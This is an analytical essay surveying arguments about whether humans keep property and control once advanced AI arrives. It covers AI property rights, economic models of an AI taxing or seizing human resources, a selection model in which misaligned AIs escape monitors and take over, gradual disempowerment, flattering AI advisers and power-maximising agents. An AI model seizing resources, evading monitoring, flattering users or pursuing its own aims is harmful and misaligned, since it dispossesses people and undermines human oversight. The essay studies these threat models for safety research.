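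Assadi also doubts that AI systems could rely on inspecting minds, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and either builder of a shared AI could hide a flaw in it. Perhaps the best reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that AI systems become obsolete too. An AI that helps to rob people because they are slow and useless must expect newer systems to treat it the same way one day. People also differ from hens, which have never owned property under the farmer's law, because people's ownership would depend on the same registers and courts as an AI's. For example, if an AI owned shares in a company that mostly belonged to people, cancelling their shares would cast doubt on its own.

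This reply works only while AI systems cannot agree on where to draw the line. "Only AI systems may own things" is a simple rule to agree on, and it would protect an AI even after it became obsolete. But the objection also weakens if most AI systems are aligned, as Christiano's 99% case assumes, because most of them would then be working for people, as if most of the human residents in the city of mice worked for the mice.

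### Rights to own, contract and sue

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want the law to give AI systems some of the rights that companies have: to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. They propose this to keep people safe, and their case does not depend on whether AI systems have feelings. They expect some capable systems to have goals that people do not share. They argue that if such systems have no rights, they and people face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. People want to switch the AI off, so it has a reason to disable them first, and people who foresee this have a reason to strike sooner.

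Trade could change these incentives. Suppose an AI does a month's work in return for a promised payment. If the AI has no legal rights, the buyer can keep the work and delete it without paying. If the AI can own money and sue, it can expect to be paid every month, and a war would end those payments. Each deal can be small, so neither side has to trust the other with much.

Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AI systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans" (quoted by Mohseni). Assadi means his argument to cover those systems, because an AI can fear a bad precedent even if it doesn't want to buy anything from people. He also thinks giving AIs rights would encourage companies to solve alignment, since an AI that could demand wages would repay its training costs only if it wanted to.

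AI systems that can own property might come to own most of it, because they can work without rest, copy themselves and reinvest nearly everything they earn. The law forbids theft but does not stop one owner's wealth from growing faster than another's, which is how the smaller holder in the 16-year example legally overtook the majority.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which AI systems would run and people would own. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Each of its actions would carry a digital certificate identifying the company, so if an action caused harm, a court could trace it to the company's assets and human owners.

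Successful A-corps will accumulate resources, but without A-corps, according to the article, the returns from automation may well go to the few companies that build and own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and distribute the proceeds, perhaps with less harm to output than taxing people causes, because an AI may not value leisure. Voters could also ban AI from critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only as it proves trustworthy.

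This reply relies on owners and voters staying in charge. An owner who dislikes what her A-corp does can take its assets as dividends and close it. But Arbel and colleagues expect the owner of a successful A-corp might let its AI managers use some of the assets for their own goals, as a kind of salary. If these salaries grew, more resources would be used for the AIs' goals with the owners' consent. Redistribution would also need governments that can tax capital across borders and still answer to their voters.

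### Why a ruler might take less than everything

If the law fails and an AI can take whatever it likes, self-interest may still limit what it takes. Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, argues this in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). He imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants people's zinc to make paperclips. If people can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI does better to buy the zinc.

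Thompson then imagines people losing their protections one at a time. If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, it takes only part of people's zinc so that they don't move to a rival's territory. If it has no rivals, it still has a reason not to take everything, because people with nothing left stop producing. The economist Mancur Olson used the same reasoning to explain why a settled autocrat taxes his subjects instead of taking all they have, as a roving bandit would.

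Let $S$ be what the AI gets in the year it seizes everything, and $s$ what it gets in each year after that. Let $T$ be the yearly yield of a tax that leaves people enough to carry on producing. The discount factor $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is the value the AI puts on a gain next year relative to the same gain now. Taxing is at least as good as seizing when

$$\frac{T}{1-\delta} \ge S + \frac{\delta s}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \delta \ge \frac{S-T}{S-s}$$

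Suppose seizure yields 100 tonnes of zinc in the first year and 10 in each later year, while the tax yields 40 every year. The tax is then worth at least as much as seizure only if $\delta$ is at least two thirds. Thompson thinks an AI would easily be this patient, since it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

But he assumes that $T$ is larger than $s$, meaning that the AI gets more each year by taxing people than it could produce after taking everything from them. Suppose instead that the AI could use the seized land and power to produce 50 tonnes a year by itself. The required $\delta$ is then 60/50, or 1.2, which is impossible. Every AI now does better by seizing, and the more patient it is, the more it gains.

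Thompson defends his assumption by appealing to comparative advantage. An AI might be better than people at mining zinc and still leave the mining to them, because its computing power is worth more in other work, such as interstellar engineering. This is a good reason not to use chips for mining while they are scarce, but a weaker reason to leave people the land and energy they live on, since an AI could use both to make and run more chips. The economics writer Noah Smith, who also relies on comparative advantage, concedes that starving people could then be profitable.

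Thompson also considers an AI that gets only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough to live on until the AI pays them in advance, as traders in precolonial west central Africa did with bandits. If the AI can easily find zinc elsewhere, it ignores them and they stay poor.

Even where Thompson's argument succeeds, it is better evidence that people would survive than that they would keep what they own. His unrivalled AI never buys anything it can take through taxes, and he notes that the same logic would lead a slave owner to feed and educate slaves when that raised their output. People would still be alive and working, but they would have lost control of most of what they made.

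### What happens when AI no longer needs people

Mohseni studies the case that Thompson mostly leaves out, in which AI gradually stops needing people. He asks whether people and AI can both be better off than they would be without each other, a relationship biologists call mutualism. For people, he compares life with AI to life before it, so people can count as better off while holding far less than 99% of resources.

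The two sides divide one unit of resources. People get a share $x$, and AI makes resources in human hands $s$ times as productive as before. (This $s$ is unrelated to Thompson's.) In the formula Mohseni uses for his calculations, a share $x$ is worth $1-e^{-sx}$ to people. Before AI, people had all the resources and $s$ was 1, so they now need a share $x_h = 1/s$ to be as well off as they were. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, people need a tenth of them.

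The AI produces $\kappa$ per unit of resources when it has people's full cooperation, which requires leaving them at least some share $\bar{x}$ to maintain their labour and institutions. Without people it produces only a fraction $\theta$ of that. Mohseni's first theorem concerns an AI that does not care about people at all. A division that makes both sides better off exists if and only if

$$\max(\bar{x}, x_h) < 1-\theta$$

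In the proof, an AI with all the resources and no help produces $\kappa\theta$. With help it produces $\kappa(1-x)$, which is more only if $x < 1-\theta$. Since $\kappa$ cancels, this threshold depends on how well the AI could manage alone, not on its raw capability.

Suppose people need a tenth of resources to live as well as they did before AI, and $\bar{x}$ is no larger than that. An AI that could produce 80% of its output without people would give up as much as 20% of resources for their help, so a deal that keeps them at least as well off as before is possible. An AI that could produce 95% alone would give up at most 5%, which would leave people worse off than before AI. Even when a good deal is possible, an AI that bargains hard can push people below their old standard of living.

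People can ask for more if they can do damage. Let $\gamma$ be the fraction of its potential output that the AI would lose in a conflict. A fully independent AI accepts a division that keeps people as well off as before only if the share they need, $x_h$, is less than $\gamma$. If that share is a tenth, people must be able to destroy more than a tenth of what the AI could produce, however large that becomes.

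Mohseni treats courts and legal rights in the same way. They protect people as long as the AI has enough to lose by breaking the law. If an AI with nothing to fear from people still obeys the law, either another AI that cares about people is enforcing it, or the AI has a built-in constraint, which is itself a form of alignment. Supporters of the property view who assume AI will be aligned can accept this and leave enforcement to aligned systems, but they then need to know whose wishes those systems follow.

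Aligned systems might also not stay in the majority. In Mohseni's selection result, variants of AI spread in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves people a share $x_a$ and a misaligned one leaves them nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability $q$ and confiscate a fraction $\sigma$ of its resources. Misaligned variants spread if and only if

$$\sigma q < x_a$$

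If aligned systems leave people 10%, a 40% chance of losing half of everything deters misaligned systems, because the expected loss of 20% is greater than that 10%. But if the monitors are drawn from the AI population, detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread. In this example, misaligned systems take over once they make up more than half of the population. The more people receive, the harsher the penalties have to be. If aligned systems left people 99%, the expected loss would have to be at least 99%.

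The selection result assumes that what an AI leaves to people doesn't help that AI spread. But people could reinvest their share in more copies of the AI that earned it. An aligned system would then grow about as fast as a misaligned one, as Christiano's aligned business would. The selection result is therefore a concern mainly for the share that people consume.

If AI does not care about people, they stay as well off as before only if one of Mohseni's other assumptions is false:

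- **AI comes to need people less and less.** New work for people might keep appearing, and its value would have to exceed the share they need. They would also have to avoid undercutting one another. Mohseni proves that if several identical groups can each supply what the AI needs, competition leaves each of them only what it would get without a deal.
- **People's power to impose costs falls behind AI output.** It might keep pace if they retained control of something every AI depends on, such as the supply of chips.
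- **AI wants what people have.** An AI with modest goals, or one that finds all it needs elsewhere, could leave people alone. Mohseni grants that they would then lose nothing.

Undercutting is a problem for the view that people can keep most resources without new collective effort. Workers or chip makers would have to bargain together to get a good price, and ordinary competition law often forbids that. A small group that controlled the chips could bargain well for itself, but everyone else would depend on how that group treated them.

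### Who would own the capital

Trammell and Patel argue that ownership would still end up with very few people even if none of this goes wrong and courts protect every owner. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because capital has needed workers. When there are more hammers than workers to use them, an extra hammer earns little and an extra worker earns more, so accumulation by the rich has tended to raise wages and limit inequality. This effect stops once robots can do the work instead of people.

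Income and wealth are already unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and the poorer half hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel doubt that a cheap house will gain much value from automation, because it doesn't help produce robots or luxuries.

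If everyone then saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks, they suggest the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But people save at different rates. If two families start with equal fortunes that earn 20% a year, and one reinvests 90% of its income while the other reinvests 50%, the first will be about 33 times as rich as the second after 50 years.

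Large investors can also earn higher returns than small ones, because young companies often grow fastest while they are private and closed to small investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Better financial technology might narrow the gap in returns. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import machines for underused workers to operate. Trammell and Patel conclude that nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who are wealthiest at the time of the transition, or to their heirs, particularly those who save the most. They see a global, highly progressive tax on capital as essentially the only remedy, unless the rich become far more generous.

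The same arithmetic applies to an AI that can own property. If its goal lies in the distant future, it has little reason to consume now and may save more than any family would. Secure property rights would then protect the AI's wealth as well as people's, even as people's share shrank. Human ownership of A-corps would avoid this in principle, but it would leave most of the world's income with a few human owners. Everyone else would depend on what those owners or their governments chose to pass on. Governments funded by oil have often been less responsive to citizens whose taxes they do not need, and a government funded by income from AI might behave the same way.

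## The view that people lose control even when their AI systems obey them

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well largely because they could not run without people. Companies needed workers and customers, states needed taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only when people believed and repeated them. AI could fill all of these roles. A government, for example, might no longer need its citizens' taxes. The paper uses "gradual disempowerment" to mean that people lose influence through many small handovers to AI, without any seizure of power.

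On this view, people can lose control without any AI disobeying them. A manager who replaces a department with AI may get exactly what she asked for, and so may a minister who automates the tax office. People influence large systems partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying. For example, a state that wants tax revenue has a reason to keep its people healthy and educated. Proponents of this view suspect that this unintended influence matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

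### Three systems that have needed people

Pay for work has made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People have money to spend mainly because their work is useful, and companies produce goods such as coffee because people with money want them. If AI does the work, people lose their wages, and companies have less reason to make what people want.

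Competition would push companies to hand work and decisions to AI. A firm that waits for a person to approve each decision is slower than one that doesn't, and copying a trained AI worker takes only computing power. Employers also pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but almost nothing comparable for AI. Even the expectation of automation encourages it. A student who thinks AI will soon do accountancy has less reason to train as an accountant, and the resulting shortage gives firms another reason to use AI.

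Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In the milder one, people grow richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy, like the larger holder in the 16-year example. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford food and housing.

The authors accept that income from capital could keep people rich for a while, but they doubt it would keep them powerful. They cite the English landed aristocracy, who started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison is only partly helpful, because the aristocrats lost power to other people, and good AI advice might have led them to invest in cotton mills themselves.

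In their account of culture, ideas, habits and stories compete to spread. Until now, all of them have needed people to spread them. This limited how harmful they could be, because a community that adopted a ruinous idea tended to fail, and the idea usually disappeared with it. If AI systems write, pass on and respond to much of what circulates, an idea could keep spreading while it ruins people.

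The paper's early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company. This shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one AI to another through public text, but it is weak evidence that such patterns will displace human culture, since people spread this one and it did little harm.

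In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, doubts that culture would turn against people who still have money. He argues that AI might produce most of the content, but people would still choose what to consume. Those who chose badly would visibly suffer, and others would copy the people who were flourishing. One of the paper's authors objected that consumers' wishes come largely from culture, so whoever produces most of it partly decides what people want.

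The court of pre-revolutionary France read Voltaire although his ideas threatened it, perhaps because no royalist was as witty. But if AI makes witty writing easy to produce, people who want content that supports their own side may get it at nearly the same quality for a small fraction of what the other side spends.

States have depended on people for money, force and administration. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers' need for taxes and soldiers helped make states more responsive. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. An automated police force would remove that check, and AI surveillance could help a state stop a protest before it grew. AI systems might also draft and interpret laws that citizens could no longer understand without AI help.

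### A state that lives on taxes from AI profits

The authors think that using a healthy system to correct a failing one can weaken the healthy system. They call this "shifting the burden", and their clearest example is taxation.

1. Companies replace workers with AI. Wages fall, and revenue from taxes on wages falls with them.
2. The government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. People can buy what they need again, so the economic problem looks solved.
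3. The treasury now depends on AI companies doing well, and much less on whether citizens are skilled or employed. Citizens depend on the treasury for nearly everything.
4. Cutting schools or restricting protest therefore costs the government less than it used to. Citizens who object can no longer hurt it much by refusing to work.
5. The companies that pay most of the tax have more influence over the government, and can use it to obtain laws that favour further automation. They can also pay for campaigns that make automation popular.

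A hypothetical example shows how much the fourth step could matter. Suppose a government collects 1,000 a year, 800 of it from people's work and spending. A general strike that halves that 800 cuts the government's revenue by 40%. If only 50 of the 1,000 comes from people's work and spending, a strike that halves that amount cuts revenue by 2.5%.

This calculation concerns a strike, but citizens can also vote. Pensioners in many democracies receive more from the state than they pay in, yet politicians are careful not to offend them. So people who stop being economically useful don't lose their political influence at once. The paper's claim is that elections would gradually matter less if nothing else forced governments to respect the results. That is harder to test, because pensioners have always lived in states that needed their children to work.

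Davidson suggests breaking the chain at the second step. A government could use AI taxes to give everyone a one-time payment, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have their own incomes without needing new payments each year. They would still rely on the state to protect their investments, and if they lost them, they could not earn more by working, as people can now.

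The burden can shift in other directions. If a government regulates AI-made media to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they read. If a country responds by giving voters more direct control over the government, whoever shapes voters' opinions gains more influence over policy. Links between systems can also be used to do harm, as when the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both policy and public attitudes.

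### What states that live on oil can tell us

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the taxation argument with rentier states, which live mainly on income from resources such as oil and much less on taxing their people. They write that citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and that a government with oil money can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. They don't estimate how large the effect is.

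Studies disagree about whether relying on oil makes countries less democratic. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that they did not generally become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on natural resources. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder democracy only in the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil industries and kept more of the profits. If they are right, the risk to democracy is greater when the income goes to the state than when it goes to private owners, and a state that taxed most AI profits would face that greater risk.

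Norway is the standard counterexample. It was an established democracy before it found large oil fields in 1969, whereas many oil states had no comparable institutions when the money arrived. It also saves much of the revenue in a public fund. Norway suggests that a democracy can survive a large resource income, but because it still taxes its citizens heavily, it is much weaker evidence about a democracy that no longer needs their taxes.

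Alaska comes closer. It has had no personal income tax since 1980, oil paid most of the state government's bills for decades, and since 1982 nearly every resident has received a yearly dividend from the state's oil fund. Alaskans kept their elections and civil rights throughout, but the dividend was less secure. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of it, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. Voters could still punish politicians for this, and in 2018 they elected a governor who had promised larger payments. But Alaskans also live under a federal government that taxes wages and a federal constitution that protects their rights, so they do not rely on the state government alone.

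The comparison with oil states could make the danger from AI look greater than it is, because many of those states were authoritarian to begin with. It could also make the danger look smaller than it is, because every oil state still needs people to staff its army, police and ministries. On balance, the evidence supports the claim that a government can become less responsive to its citizens when its money comes from elsewhere, but it doesn't show that a democracy would collapse for that reason.

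*Position* (2026) proposes taxing AI by the token (the small unit of text that a language model processes) and also uses the comparison with oil states. It urges governments to pass the tax before they lose their reason to care about citizens. The timing makes sense, but a successful token tax would itself bring about the second step of the chain, so it would protect people only if voters kept enough power to decide how the government spent the money.

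### Would a loyal AI for each person be enough?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks people would mostly avoid losing control if each had an AI system that faithfully represented them. This is called single-single alignment, where one AI serves one person or organisation. The AI could invest its user's money, explain proposed laws and warn the user if a new company structure would leave them without control. Greenblatt finds it hard to believe that shareholders, board members or politicians with good advisers would let themselves be disempowered. He doesn't assume that they would cooperate, but he expects each person's wish to keep power to be enough for some people to keep most of it.

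One of the paper's authors replied that loyal representatives "won't necessarily be able to solve important collective action problems in our favor". Free-riding is one such problem, and he described another, an arms race among several small states that each have their own AI diplomats. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, but they might also compete to make irreversible threats, or a state with weaker diplomats might refuse a complicated deal for fear of losing power under it later. He was not certain of his claim, and said his view depended on whether collective action becomes easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together.

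His other example was monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have honest human advocates. The advocates can see that the city wants the land, but they can't always do business as freely as people who work for themselves. As a result, they become a small and poor interest group. Even monkeys with investments eventually have to sell, and then rent uses up what they have left.

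A defender of the paper tried to isolate why the advocates would be poorer by imagining two rival teams of people and AI. The people in team A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The people in team B ask for the same thing, but insist on staying in charge. He expected that if only the more powerful team survived, team A would win, but its people would no longer be in power.

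Greenblatt answered that B's AI can seek power the same way A's does, while still deferring to B's people about how to use what it gains. This is Christiano's strategy-stealing argument again. The AI also has to keep B's people alive, but Greenblatt estimated that feeding everyone in the world costs only about 1% of present output. A critic pointed out that letting people live as comfortably as they do today would cost close to 100%. The objection matters most early on, because if output grew a hundredfold, today's living standards would cost about 1% of it.

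Greenblatt also considered a case in which alignment is not yet solved. Suppose the two teams are AI companies, and B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead. Whoever finishes first takes everything. B pauses for a month to make its AI safe, and the work succeeds half the time. B then needs a lead of more than a month, which it has in one third of cases, so its chance of finishing first with a safe AI is

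$$\frac{2}{6}\times\frac{1}{2}=\frac{1}{6}$$

Without the pause or the alignment problem, B's chance would have been one half. B's people lose two thirds of what they could have expected, which is serious, but the loss happens only once. Greenblatt thought the main disagreement might be whether keeping AI loyal sets people back once or indefinitely.

A recurring loss from keeping people in charge matters far more than a one-time loss. Suppose teams A and B start with equal resources, and only B keeps people in charge. If B loses a fifth of its resources once and both teams then grow at the same rate, B keeps about 44% of the total. If B's yearly growth factor is instead a fifth smaller than A's, B has about 1% after 20 years. Greenblatt's conclusion therefore requires the recurring loss to be close to zero. The paper's conclusion requires a loss that persists even when an AI can do all the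 work without supervision and only rarely ask what its owner wants.

The two sides also mean different things by an obedient AI. One of the authors wrote that his argument applies to AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts among those wishes without doing anything outrageous, but not to AI that pursues what humanity would want after careful reflection. If a person prefers to hear that her country is winning a race that will ruin it, an AI that tells her this is obedient in the first sense. Greenblatt expects people to ask for honest advice and usually get it. Davidson shares much of his optimism but warns that companies may not sell truthful AI if flattering AI is more popular.

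Some people would ignore their advisers' good advice. Christiano argued that if people spend on themselves while unaligned AI saves for the future, the AI gets a one-time advantage, and those who do save can still keep pace. The same reasoning applies here. If only 1% of people listened, human influence might shrink a hundredfold, but it would not keep shrinking.

A personal AI representative can also do little for a user who owns nothing. Greenblatt's proposal would help people use the power they already have, and he considers it quite plausible that a smaller group will end up with much more power than everyone else. Critics have asked what an AI could do for a labourer whose work is worthless, particularly if a government could run tens of thousands of better systems against it. The representatives would have to be available early enough to protect people's votes and savings, and someone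 would have to pay for them. Kulveit and colleagues include AI representatives for ordinary people among their remedies, so they dispute only whether the representatives would be enough.

### Institutions with ends of their own

Many AI systems will work for companies, ministries and armies rather than individuals. Christiano's list of ways strategy-stealing could fail included institutions that pursue their own aims. A ministry may protect its budget even though no minister, official or citizen would choose that as a goal for society. AI systems that serve the ministry faithfully will protect its budget more effectively.

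Institutions have so far been fairly weak agents because they can act only through people. Officials leak, resign, misunderstand orders and pursue their own careers, and a company that mistreats its staff loses them. An institution staffed by AI would have fewer of these problems. The paper's argument therefore requires only that human staff limit what institutions can do, not that institutions already control their leaders.

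One author believes leaders already have less freedom than they seem to. A chief executive or prime minister partly serves her own interests, but she also serves the organisation, which rewards her for it with money and status. The United Kingdom acts in the King's name, and its tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King doesn't decide what taxes to collect or how to spend them. People could similarly become nominal owners of an AI-run economy.

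But British kings did not lose their power through a gradual process that nobody noticed. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I after a civil war, and opponents later drove out James II, so later monarchs had good reason to give way peacefully. On this reading, the history of the monarchy resembles a forcible AI takeover at least as much as a gradual one, and it suggests that powerful people usually notice when they are losing power.

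On this view, governments face a dilemma. If a government's AI systems are loyal to the state as a whole, people may end up approving decisions that they no longer make. If the systems are loyal to the president personally, the country has gone a long way towards dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials would not foresee the first outcome and change the systems' instructions. They could try to write instructions that protect citizens and require courts and elections to approve any change. Whether that would work depends on who controls the instructions, which is easier to answer than whether institutions act independently of the people in them.

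### Missing scenarios and the meaning of control

Early critics complained that the paper never gave a step-by-step account of how everyone could lose. One asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win an election by pointing out that people were starving while the country built gold statues for AI gods. He thought the danger was small as long as AI systems did not lie outrageously, they had no strong property rights, and no world war was under way.

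An author replied that serious disempowerment was possible without any of the three fully breaking down. Competition can do great damage even if nobody lies, and AI systems can make most decisions without owning anything. A chief executive who sees that her company is doing harm can close a department, but this achieves little if every rival is doing the same harm. He expected the limits on AI rights to fail first.

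Davidson wrote a scenario in which about 20 companies in several rival blocs build advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it for customers. The AI systems don't seek power, but they spend part of what they earn on worthless projects. People who tolerate this get ahead of those who don't, so they adopt beliefs that justify it. They treat warnings as insults and buy AI systems that flatter them and play down the danger. In the end, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that diverts more than 99% of its output to its own aims.

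This story depends on AI that is somewhat misaligned, so it doesn't cover the case in which AI obeys. Davidson then tried a version in which alignment is solved. Companies might still decline to sell truthful AI because its answers embarrassed them, leaving honest and well-advised people with less than 1% of the world's wealth. Those people could keep that share by copying their rivals' investments, but they would be outvoted if society decided by majority vote how to use the stars.

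He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought it unlikely. He guesses that total human disempowerment with alignment solved is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He can't see why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would fail to make a deal once they saw what was coming. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, is far more worried. Kulveit and colleagues quote his 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity gradually gives up control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. Critch did not assume that the AI would be loyal, so the two estimates don't directly contradict each other.

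For most people, the difference between the two sides may matter less than it seems. Davidson accepts that states could stop caring about citizens whose work has no value, and that owners and officials would then hold nearly all the power. That outcome would still count as a success by Christiano's 99% measure.

Another complaint is that the paper never defines the control that people are supposed to lose. One commenter tried a strict definition, under which people have control if whatever they all chose would happen. A more practical test is whether a majority of citizens could have a particular data centre switched off. In a liberal democracy today they often could not, at least not quickly, because the law protects its owner. If that counts as disempowerment, it began long before AI. Another commenter answered that a large majority can change the law if it cares enough and includes enough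 powerful people, so the example mostly shows how unequally people share power.

Kulveit and colleagues propose some measurements, including AI's share of national output, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. These would track how much AI does, but not whether it would change course if its owners objected. It would be more informative to record how many people must object to reverse an AI system's decision, how long the reversal takes, and how much money and effort they spend on it. If those numbers rose year after year while the AI systems continued to follow their instructions, that would be good evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' view.

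## The view that human values lose unless competition is limited

People could keep control of their AI systems and their institutions and still lose most resources because of what they want. In a talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether goodness can compete. Competition rewards power, which is not the same as goodness, so anyone who trades some goodness for power may be more likely to win. He listed consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak among the things people might lose this way. He was thinking about the very long run, not the next hundred years. He also assumed that a good future requires agents who are trying to bring it about and have a decent share of power.

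### Human labour and human values

Carlsmith thinks human labour will be hopelessly uncompetitive once technology approaches its limits. He points out that those who expect customers will always want human priests and poets are assuming the customers will be people who still have money.

Even so, human values could remain competitive. Carlsmith distinguishes labour from the values that direct it and from the things those values favour. When a parent hires a guard to protect her children, the guard does the work, her care for the children directs it, and the children benefit. Most workers today work partly for their own welfare, so the three usually overlap in the same person. With aligned AI they could be separate, because AI would do the work and people would decide what it was for. Carlsmith finds this picture strange and doubts that skill and values separate so neatly, but he uses it to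 isolate the problem that interests him.

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for whatever must be given up to make an AI do what people want. Carlsmith supposes that this tax has fallen to zero and asks how much people's values would still disadvantage them. For example, a person who refuses to lie has fewer ways to win a negotiation, even if her AI represents her perfectly. He thinks this thought experiment most clearly explains why gradual disempowerment could remain a danger after researchers had solved alignment.

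### Competition that an agreement could end

Negative-sum competition leaves every party worse off than an agreement they could have made. In an arms race, each side builds weapons because the other does, though both would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings elsewhere. A race to settle the universe could waste material in the same way.

The remedy is for the competitors to agree to stop. Carlsmith admits that this is hard, but he is fairly optimistic, because nobody wants the waste and better technology may help parties make promises that others can rely on. The waste also doesn't put good values at a particular disadvantage, since two AI systems that wanted only paperclips would have the same reason to stop racing each other.

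Carlsmith thinks writers often confuse this problem with a harder one, in which one side wins because of what it wants. An agreement can't solve the harder problem if the winner likes the contest as it is.

### Power maximisers

His main example is the power maximiser, an agent that wants growth and resources for their own sake. He called such agents "locusts" in the talk but later regretted the name because it made them sound like pests. If burning a whole galaxy would get an agent to the next one 1% sooner, a power maximiser would burn it, while an AI that wants paperclips would refuse because it needs the galaxy's material to make them.

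People could offer the paperclip AI a deal in which neither side burns galaxies, and both would gain. They have no similar deal to offer the power maximiser, which doesn't regard the burning as a loss. It may also enjoy building weapons, in which case it would have no reason to sign an arms treaty. People could still copy its strategy, but they would destroy the resources they were competing for.

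How much damage power maximisers could do depends partly on whether attacking in space takes fewer resources than defending. If it doesn't, whoever reaches a galaxy first can hold it with few resources, and power maximisers would ruin only what they reached first. One commenter on the talk was about 80% confident that defence has the advantage, and estimated that leaving power maximisers alone would lose roughly 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith was surprised that people felt so sure about space warfare.

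Power maximisers could emerge without anyone designing them. If a company's AI systems seek profit for their owners, versions that begin to value profit for its own sake may compete slightly better and spread. Carlsmith sees this as a steady pressure that could act on any competing agent, so the first worrying agents might be only partly power maximisers.

He also conceded a weakness in the argument. He could choose any rival from all possible value systems, and it would be astonishing if none of them had an advantage over ours. But imagining an unbeatable rival doesn't show that real competition will produce it. There is also no single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land.

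In a reply to Christiano, Wei Dai gave the less exotic example of people who want to kill everyone, for instance to end suffering, and who could build AI systems with that goal. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage, since they don't need to protect anything.

### Would a world of power maximisers be worthless?

Carlsmith thinks such a world could be very bad, but he warns against imagining it as mindless slime. Power maximisers would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be highly intelligent and keep learning. They would also be conscious if every mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, but nobody knows whether that is true. He is less hopeful about love, because agents that cooperate with equals may have no reason to be kind to the weak.

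*When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), a talk by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, is also about how human values might survive among many competing AI systems. Millidge is more hopeful, partly because humans share many values with other animals. If competition has often led to similar values, it might do so again. But animals care for their young because the young are helpless and carry their parents' genes. An AI that can make fully capable copies of itself has no comparable reason to care for anything helpless.

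An audience member asked Carlsmith why he expected competition to erode goodness when markets reward companies for giving people what they want. He answered that markets serve wants in proportion to the money behind them. An AI that wants staples and one that wants paperclips could both gain from trading with each other without benefiting any person.

### Scruples, drift and haste

Carlsmith listed several other ways good values could be a handicap. An agent willing to lie and steal has more options than one that isn't. The most effective methods might also involve tyranny or suffering, which a decent agent would count as a loss and a ruthless one would not. Dai had suggested that an unaligned AI might gain resources fastest by running programs that suffer, and that it might even choose a cruel method because decent rivals would refuse to copy it. Christiano wasn't sure this last strategy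 was possible.

An agent can also save money by caring less about value drift, which is change in what it or its successors want. It can then skip the expense of checking that its copies and descendants share its aims and correcting them if they don't. An agent may also win a race by not stopping to reflect, even if it would have been horrified by its plan if it had thought about it.

Some of these handicaps may be small. A rival can have scruples too, and a trader with a reputation for honesty often gets better terms than a known cheat. Free societies have also done well against dictatorships, but Carlsmith points out that this record covers only about a century, and that untried political arrangements might beat them.

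Game theorists disagree about whether competition between states must make them neglect their citizens. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes a talk by Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI, who argued that competition can settle into an equilibrium that protects citizens' welfare under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete. Such an equilibrium may be less likely when many states and companies compete.

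### Carlsmith's remedy and its dangers

If some values win because of their content, the obvious remedy is to stop agents with those values from appearing or growing strong enough to matter. Carlsmith's examples include a ban on creating power maximisers and limits on space settlement, reproduction, technological progress and military growth. He thinks the best futures would need a good deal of this, but it frightens him. He compares it to Cronus eating his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him.

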